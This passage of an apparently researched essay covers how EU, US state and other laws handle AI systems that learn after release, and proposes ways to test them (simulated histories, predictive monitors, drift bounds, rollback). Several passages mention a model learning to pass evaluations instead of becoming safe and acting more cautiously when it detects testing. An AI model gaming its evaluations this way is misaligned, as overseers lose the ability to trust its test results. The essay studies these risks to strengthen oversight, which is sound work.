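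The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the details of testing, and providers can sign it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories run light tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training or a wider release. They also monitor models in service and update their report to the Commission when they have reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The code gives the example of a material change in capabilities through further training, extra tools or more computing at the time of use. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the changed model.

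For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months. The exceptions, such as for a model that has not changed since the last report, are much the same as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Small changes are counted cumulatively because the comparison is with the last report. However, a test of the model alone would still miss skills that customers' agents have accumulated.

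### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model could become a frontier model through retraining alone. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

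SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model meets that description, and must follow those frameworks. This could work well if a developer commits to comparing each version with the last one it reported on, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer could also choose a vague one. The law requires summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. It sets no such schedule for models that customers use.

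A separate California law on training data covers retraining more explicitly. It requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data each time they release a substantial modification, including retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. But the documentation describes the data, so it would not reveal a new dangerous ability.

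New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), describes modified models in nearly the same words as California's law. Unlike California's law, the act gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator might use this power to clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

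Colorado's 2024 act came closest to the EU's exemption. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or loans. The act's text, reproduced by the software industry group BSA (2024) with its own proposed edits, did not count a change as a substantial modification if it resulted from continued learning, the deployer or its contractor had predetermined it in the first impact assessment, and the technical documentation included it. The EU requires the provider to predict the changes, but Colorado would have left this to the organisation using the system, which often knows less about how the system learns.

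On 14 May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. The new law takes effect in January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a substantial modification is a deliberate change that materially alters a system's use, so ordinary learning would rarely qualify. But developers must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of "material updates", which include changes to a model's parameters likely to materially affect its performance in its intended use. They don't have to test the system again.

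### South Korea, China and Britain

None of these countries appears to have a general AI rule specifically for learning after release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This wording is broad enough to include drift, but it doesn't specify when developers must retest.

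Under China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, providers should have a process for repeating their security assessment after important model updates. Retraining a model could count as such an update, but it is less clear that changes to an agent's notes would. Britain has no general AI law with a comparable rule and relies mainly on existing regulators, such as the MHRA for medical devices.

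### An assistant whose memory grows for a year

Suppose Company A trains a model, Company B sells an office assistant built on it, and Company C uses the assistant for a year. The weights stay fixed, but the assistant keeps notes on C's work, including which job applicants C's managers liked. At first, staff ask it only to summarise applications. By the end of the year, it compares candidates so persuasively that staff largely rely on its comparisons to decide who gets an interview.

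In December 2026, this change creates few legal duties. Company A must keep its documentation current, but its model has not changed. If A has signed the EU code and its model carries systemic risk, it would have to update its report if it learned that memory had materially changed what the model can do in use. A may never learn this, because the notes belong to B's product and C's account. California does not require a new transparency report from A, because A has not released a modified version. Companies B and C did not train a frontier model, so SB 53 does not apply to them.

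From December 2027, hiring will be a high-risk use in the EU, and the main question will be who counts as the provider. The European Commission consulted this year on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary in the legal newsletter datalawgy, a company that presents its system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses is treated as intending them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. On this view, B may have been selling a high-risk system from the start. If so, it would have to assess the assistant, describe in advance how memory could change it, and monitor the results.

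If B had clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the provider's duties could pass to C. Under Article 25, a company takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. C would then have to assess an assistant it did not build. B would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. CERRE points out that B might still have to cooperate under another paragraph of Article 25, and that it is unclear how the two paragraphs interact.

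CERRE also doubts that Article 25 suits systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. In this example, nobody at C decided to use the assistant to select applicants. The company relied on it more as its notes improved. Treating C as the provider would protect applicants, but CERRE warns that a low threshold for doing so could turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers of high-risk systems.

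Even if B assessed the assistant at the start, lawyers could disagree about whether a growing memory counts as a change to the system. A company's database of applicants grows every day, and nobody would call each new record a modification of the software that searches it. However, the Act's preamble describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". A sensible test would be whether a note affects how the assistant handles new cases, so a stored rule about which applicants to prefer would count as a change but a stored address would not.

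From January 2027, C would have to tell applicants in Colorado that it uses the assistant in such decisions, if the assistant counts as covered technology. A rejected applicant could ask for the assistant's version number, but this would identify B's software and not the notes the assistant had written. The same version might have had very different notes when it was used for one applicant in January and another in December. B would have to tell C about material updates, but the law defines these as updates, patches, releases, revisions or new versions, and the assistant's own notes do not fit that list well.

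### A coding model retrained several times a day

Suppose a company retrains a coding model on live use every five hours. Writing software is not on the EU's list of high-risk purposes, so the rules on substantial modification don't normally apply. If the model counts as general-purpose, the EU's rules for such models apply. Those rules are already in force, and the company's duties under them depend on where the model came from.

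If the company trained the model itself, all the updates belong to the life of one model and it must keep the documentation current. If it started from another company's model, it may at first have no duties as a model provider. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and each update takes 10²¹. The updates reach a third of the original computing after

10²⁴ / 10²¹ = 1,000 updates

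or about seven months. After that, the company would probably count as the provider of a new model, but only if the updates count together as one modification. If each counts separately, the company will never reach the limit. (The figures are again invented.)

If the model also carries systemic risk and its provider has signed the code, each update is a deliberate change. The provider must complete a full assessment before releasing a material change, but a single five-hour update will rarely be material. The provider could therefore release about 876 versions in six months with only light tests. After six months, it would have to compare the model with its last report if the model was among its most capable. Applying the materiality test to the total change since the last report would give earlier warning and seems closer to the code's purpose.

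It is unclear how the AI Act applies to A/B tests, such as Cursor's trial of Composer. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that an A/B test could count either as research on the new version or as releasing it. The Act provides a supervised route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but not for those of general-purpose models. Treating A/B tests as releases would apply the duties of release to each trial, while treating them as research would let a company serve an unassessed version to many people by calling it a test.

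Under California's SB 53, the company has to report only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and an update makes it a substantially modified version. Nobody is likely to argue that this requires 1,752 transparency reports a year. It is less clear whether each update should be compared with the previous version or with the last version reported. If it is compared with the previous version, a series of small updates might never require another report. SB 53 leaves this choice to the developer, and New York's law will initially have the same gap.

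Programmers who only use the model have no duty to assess it under any of these laws. But when a business builds a high-risk product on the model, every update changes a component of a system that the business has already assessed. CERRE treats even a single replacement of the underlying model as a possible substantial modification. The model's provider must keep its documentation for such customers up to date, but this duty does not necessarily require a warning before each update. The business would be safer with a contract that lets it stay on one fixed version until it has tested the next.

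## Proposals for assessing systems while they learn

A business that uses a fixed version of a model can test the next version before switching, but it cannot do this when the system learns from the business's own work. Researchers have proposed several ways to assess systems that keep changing, but most have not been implemented. They have tried some parts, such as restoring an earlier skill library after a bad update, but mostly to improve performance rather than to detect danger. The most useful proposal that developers could adopt now is probably to copy some of the systems in service at intervals and test the copies.

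### Simulated histories

Ideally, testers would examine a system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user. They propose a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a controlled environment in which a system gathers experience before release. The procedure would be roughly this:

1. Start many copies from one snapshot and give each a different history, spread over several sessions.
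2. After each output, give the copy feedback and let it update its memory or weights as it would in service.
3. At regular intervals, switch off learning and test the copy's capabilities and propensities.
4. Switch learning back on and continue.

Testers can write the histories that the system learns from, which lets them compare conditions or imitate an attacker. They can also use simulated users who react to the system's latest action, or let the system choose its next task. The results should indicate how often ordinary use produces a dangerous system, how much effort an attacker would need to produce one, and whether capabilities eventually stop growing.

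Some experiments described earlier resemble a small sandbox. Shao and colleagues, for instance, repeatedly tested a service agent during 100 simulated customer conversations, but they did not set out to map the range of systems that one release could become.

One problem with testing a system while it learns is that it also learns from the tests. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that a model under continuous evaluation may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Switching off learning during the test prevents this, but it also hides any ability that depends on learning. For example, an agent in a long hacking exercise might take notes on the network and do better as it goes. It would be better to test a copy with learning left on, then delete it. Testers would have to disconnect the copy from any memory it shares with live agents.

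Even if a developer deletes the tested copies so that no live instance has ever seen a safety test, keeping only the updates that score well on that test gradually selects for systems that pass it. The developer would need to reserve some tests for assessment alone.

A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Barez imagines a model that learns to be more cautious when it meets formal queries or systematic probing. Giving the system a realistic history might make a test harder to recognise, although a hacking exercise could still stand out if that history consists of six months of payroll work.

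### Forecasting how a system will change

Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the sandbox results to train "predictive monitors", which forecast how a deployed system will change. Each simulated history supplies examples of a state, the interactions that followed, and the capabilities and propensities that testers later measured. In the notation used earlier, the monitor learns a function

b(t + h) ≈ f(z_t, x_(t+1), …, x_(t+h))

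where b is the profile of capabilities and propensities, z_t is the state now, the x's are the next h inputs, and h is how far ahead the forecast looks. This is an ordinary prediction problem, so the monitor's designers don't need to understand how the system works inside.

The forecasts should come with reliable probabilities. If a monitor gives each of 200 instances a 10% chance of crossing a danger threshold, about 20 of them should cross it. The monitor should also raise an alarm when a system becomes harder to predict or when somebody seems to be steering it. Forecasting further ahead is harder because a system's outputs affect what its users ask next.

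Monitors of this kind are almost untried. Pacchiardi and colleagues give only one example, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulated in its context window. Forecasting months of changes to memory or weights is much harder than predicting learning within one session. Examples of dangerous change may also be scarce. If one simulated history in a thousand produced a dangerous system, 10,000 histories would supply only about ten examples to learn from.

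### Chaos and attractors

A forecast works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up alike. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

Here d is the difference between two copies and λ is its exponential growth rate. Suppose testers can measure a system's profile to within 0.1 points, want forecasts accurate to within 10 points, and λ is 0.1 per session. The forecast error would exceed 10 points after ln(100) / 0.1, or about 46 sessions. Measuring ten times more accurately would add only 23 sessions. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured λ for a deployed agent. Weather forecasts fail at long range because small measurement errors grow in the same way, even though meteorologists know the equations well.

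Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible at every level of learning. Another obstacle they describe is that a system may have several attractors, which are sets of states it moves towards and then tends to stay in. For example, an agent that happens to succeed with one method may save a note about it, retrieve the note for the next task, succeed again and strengthen the note. Another copy that began with a different method might settle into different habits.

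Testers who see only one attractor may wrongly conclude that there are no others. If 1% of realistic histories lead to a dangerous attractor, the chance that none of 20 simulated histories reaches it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An attacker can search for a history that leads to it, and the system may stay there long after the attack ends.

Shao and colleagues' service agent, for instance, became much less safe only after about 60 rounds, so a sandbox test that stopped after 50 would have missed the change. One run can't establish whether the agent had reached an attractor.

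Pacchiardi and colleagues have two replies. One is that the severity of both obstacles is an empirical question, so evaluators should start building sandboxes to test today's memory systems. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't provide the assurance a safety assessor needs. A single pair of diverging histories can demonstrate chaos, but ruling it out would require a guarantee about every possible state, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge.

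Their other reply is that developers can choose learning methods that are easier to predict. A contractive update rule brings different states closer together when they receive the same input:

d(next) ≤ k × d, with k below 1

If k is 0.9, a difference between two copies falls to a tenth after 22 updates. If the copies start out identical but keep receiving different inputs, and each update adds at most δ to the difference, the difference never exceeds δ / (1 − k), or 10δ. However, the effects of early experience fade at the same rate, which is a serious drawback in a product meant to remember a lesson for a year.

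Developers could also limit how much experience a system accumulates before someone retests it, based on how far ahead forecasts are reliable. In the example above, learning would stop after at most 46 sessions. These design choices are all voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that regulation will probably be needed too.

### Artificial memories and copies of real ones

Instead of simulating an agent's whole history, testers could fill its memory with invented notes before testing it, which would take fewer resources. The main weakness, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, is that such notes would lack the chains of cause and effect found in real ones. For example, an error in March may lead to a workaround in April, which then affects how the agent builds a tool in June. Someone who wrote all three notes at once could easily miss these connections.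 The approach would also increase the resources needed for auditing.

Evaluators could check how much this matters by comparing agents with invented memories to agents with real memories of the same size and subject. If both groups scored similarly on dangerous tasks, invented memories might be good enough.

The essay's other main option is to test the AI at regular intervals during deployment. For storage-based learning, the evaluator would copy an instance's memory, load it into an isolated system with the same model and scaffold, and run the tests there. Because the tests use the instance's real history, nobody has to guess what users will do. However, they find problems only after those problems have arisen in deployment, and frequent audits would take a lot of resources, according to the essay.

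Privacy is another obstacle, because an assistant's memory may contain medical details, source code or opinions about job applicants. The operator could run the tests inside the customer's own account and send the evaluator only the scores, but then the evaluator couldn't read the transcripts to check whether a failure was actually a refusal. The operator could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share their memories, but people with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer. The operator would also have to remove working passwords and network access from the copy to keep a hacking test from reaching real computers.

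Companies may decide to skip these assessments and test systems with empty memories. The essay expresses cautious optimism that such tests will suffice when systems learn only text and the learning has limited effects. Froger and colleagues' results give some support for this view on capabilities, since experience with ordinary tasks barely changed the share of tasks that agents could solve at least once. The optimism seems misplaced for refusals, because Zhao and colleagues' agents learned only text, from harmless tasks, and still became more willing to carry out harmful requests.

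### How many instances to test

When every user's assistant learns separately, an evaluator can examine only a sample. Suppose a share p of instances has acquired some dangerous ability, and the evaluator tests n of them at random. If the test never misses, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this 95%, the evaluator needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of instances that have changed | Instances to test |
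|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A company could manage the first sample if most of the testing were automatic. If it found nothing, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of its instances had changed. In a product with a million users, nearly 10,000 assistants could still be dangerous.

Real tests also miss some changed instances. If the test detects only half of them, the first sample must grow from 299 to 598. False alarms are an even bigger problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a sample of 299 would produce about 15 false alarms alongside three instances that had changed, and the evaluator would have to examine all 18 more closely.

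Evaluators can test fewer instances if they choose them by their history. Suppose 0.1% of all instances have changed, and half of those are among the 2% whose notes mention security most often. The rate within that group is 2.5%, so a random sample of 119 from it would have about a 95% chance of including at least one changed instance. The evaluators would still need to test some random instances outside the group, because an ability could appear where nobody expected it.

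If the developer pools learning across users, the sampling problem mostly disappears, and the main question is how often to test.

### When to test again

An operator can retest a system on fixed dates, after a set amount of learning, or when a quick check suggests it has changed. Company frameworks already contain versions of all three.

| When to retest | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
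| On a schedule, such as every six months | Rapid change between dates | Predictable, but partly wasted on systems that have barely changed |
| After a set amount of learning, such as 500 sessions | A few unusual experiences with large effects | Rises with use |
| After a measured change, such as a 3-point rise on a short test | Any ability the short test doesn't cover | Low for each check, plus a full assessment after every alarm |

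Scheduled assessments take place even if nobody has noticed a problem, but a model retrained every few hours could change a great deal before the next one.

Basing assessments on the amount of learning directs effort to the most active systems, but that amount is a poor guide to how much the learning matters. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent by training it on only 33 successful attempts, whereas an agent could read thousands of invoices and learn nothing that matters to a safety assessor. The unit of measurement also matters, since a count of weight updates would stay at zero for an agent that learns by writing notes.

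Quick checks can be much cheaper than regular full assessments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full assessment costs $10,000 and finds any dangerous ability, while a quick check costs $10 and has a 1% false-alarm rate. A full assessment every 30 days costs about $120,000 a year and finds a new ability after 15 days on average. Daily quick checks cost $3,650 a year, plus about $36,500 for the full assessments triggered by three or four false alarms. If each check has a 30% chance of detecting a new ability, daily checks detect it after about three days on average.

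But if the ability lies outside what the quick check covers, the operator will find it only when a false alarm triggers a full assessment, after about 100 days on average. This assumes that each day's errors are independent, although a test that misses something once may well miss it every time. It is therefore probably best to run quick checks often and a full assessment after an alarm, a large amount of learning or a fixed period, whichever comes first. Frequent checks also need an error budget, or false alarms will accumulate.

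annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule for highly capable models. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It would then have to wait at least ten days, and perhaps eventually 90, before its staff could use that version for anything except safety tests. The post suggests longer waits over time, partly because problems involving memory are harder to find in short tests.

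If a developer applied this rule to a model retrained every five hours, staff would always be using a version at least 48 updates old. Their feedback would be difficult to train on, because conversations that old can destabilise training, as they did in Fallah and colleagues' much smaller system. The rule also misses storage-based learning, because an agent can fill its memory without changing the hash of its weights. An auditor would need a hash of the whole snapshot, including memory and scaffold.

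### Limits on drift

Barez suggests a "drift bound", a measurable limit on how far a deployed model may move from the state that testers evaluated. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new assessment. Comparing the model with that original state prevents bio-creep, in which small declines accumulate because each version is compared only with the one before it.

The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The distance between old and new weights is easy to calculate, but it is a weak indicator of behaviour. In work by Liu, Lu and colleagues, models learned six sets of material even though every weight stayed close to its released value.

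A better measure compares outputs. For a given prompt, let D be the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of possible outputs. If D is at most 0.01, the chance of a successful answer to that prompt has changed by at most one percentage point. This guarantee covers only one prompt, and small changes can accumulate over many steps. If an agent takes 100 steps, and the output probabilities at each step may shift by 0.01, its behaviour could differ in up to 63% of its runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

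Averages can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose testers use 9,900 ordinary prompts and 100 harmful ones, and the refusal rate on the harmful ones falls from 95% to 50%. If D is 0.45 on the harmful prompts and zero on the rest, the average across all 10,000 is only 0.0045. A drift bound would therefore need separate limits for each dangerous area, and evaluators would again have to know in advance which areas to test.

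Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns while deployed. If the developer also keeps old snapshots of the model, the logs and snapshots together could help find the cause of a problem. Suppose testers discover a new hacking ability after 1,752 updates. They can test the middle version, discard the half of the sequence that can't contain the change, and repeat. Eleven tests would identify the update that introduced the ability, if the tests are reliable and the ability persisted once it appeared. The log would then show what the model had learned from just before that update. Storing every version of a model with a trillion weights would take about 1,750 terabytes at one byte per weight. Keeping fewer versions would save space but make the search less precise.

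### Protecting and inspecting the safe parts

Barez also suggests separating a system into stable parts, which produce its safe behaviour, and changeable parts, which learn. This is hard within a neural network because the same weights may contribute to both refusals and useful skills.

Agents with fixed weights and a separate memory already have a simple version of this division. The refusals of Zhao and colleagues' agents still weakened, even though their weights had not changed. The stable part takes input from the changeable part, so keeping the stable part intact doesn't ensure that it will behave as before.

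Evaluators could also inspect the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates. Barez compares this to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself. If, say, 50 features were responsible, checking them might take less work than trying thousands of prompts and might reveal a weakness before the model's behaviour changed.

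Researchers don't yet have mature tools for following such features through training, since current methods mostly describe a fixed model. Retraining might also produce the same behaviour through different features, in which case an evaluator would learn little from the old ones. For agents that learn through notes, the evaluator would have to observe the features' activity while the model reads its notes, because inspecting the weights alone would reveal nothing wrong. The method seems more promising for refusals than for capabilities, because a new ability may come from features that nobody has identified.

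In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, given in 2025 and 2026, Chan looks for technical solutions in research on catastrophic forgetting and in the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of knowledge as a web, where revising one belief can force changes to others. If a model's knowledge is connected in a similar way, testing only the area an update targeted isn't enough. Consistent with this view, Liu, Lu and colleagues found losses on a common-sense test after teaching their models other material.

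### Returning to an earlier state

Rollback means restoring an earlier snapshot after a bad update. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system that learns how to manage an agent's memory. The system begins with four basic skills: inserting, updating and deleting memories, and leaving them alone. After every 100 training steps, a language model reviews typical failures and makes up to three changes to the skill library. The system keeps a snapshot of the best library so far and returns to it if a change lowers performance. Training stops if several rounds bring no improvement.

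This shows that automatic rollback is practical for skill libraries, but MemSkill uses it during training, on questions with known answers, and triggers it when task performance falls. A safety rollback would also have to respond when a dangerous ability increases, which may happen while ordinary performance is improving. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose something closer to this, a "circuit-breaker" that would pause or reverse learning when the same untested monitors detect that a system has become unpredictable or encountered unfamiliar conditions.

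Rollback also discards useful learning. If an operator tests once a month, returning to the last snapshot known to be safe could erase a month of experience. When the system stores what it learns in readable notes, the operator may be able to delete only the harmful ones. When the learning is in the weights, the operator would usually have to discard everything learned since the last safe version or repeat the training without the suspected data. Neither method can recall a file that an agent has already sent or a skill that another agent has already copied.

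### Whether output filters are enough

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue against the view that filters make these assessments unnecessary because they can block harmful outputs whatever the system has learned. They accept that filters will remain useful, particularly for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, but argue that a learning system may develop abilities that filters miss or catch too late. Developers set up their monitors using tests of the released system, so the monitors may also raise false alarms about requests that the system has since learned to handle properly.

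This argument is weaker for harms that are visible in a single output. A filter that recognises malware should work equally well whether the agent learned to write it in training or after deployment. Filters are less reliable when the harm comes from a long series of steps that each look ordinary, such as a slow network intrusion.

Even a good filter doesn't cancel the effect of drift. In the earlier example, a system completed 3% of harmful requests at first and 30% after its refusals weakened. A filter that stopped 90% of the harmful completions would reduce these figures to 0.3% and 3%. The filter would make users much safer, but the risk would still have grown tenfold since the assessment.

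### Who would carry out the tests

Barez suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, which would let regulators see how a model behaves as it runs. No regulator described here does this for a learning AI system, but outside evaluators may soon have better access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leading AI companies committed in September to give outside evaluators access to training, evaluation and deployment similar to what employees have. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, recommends that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. It warns that the commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

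A useful claim about a learning system would cover a period of time, for example that no version in service since June had scored above a stated level on a hacking test. An evaluator could check this by retesting a random sample of stored snapshots.

Government institutes could help to standardise such checks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a system. The institute wants to develop better practices with companies without making them compulsory, and these practices might later inform formal standards. Evaluators may find it harder to get access to a system's memory than to its weights. A developer can show an evaluator every version of its own model, but when a customer's agent keeps its notes on the customer's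 computers, the evaluator also needs the customer's permission.
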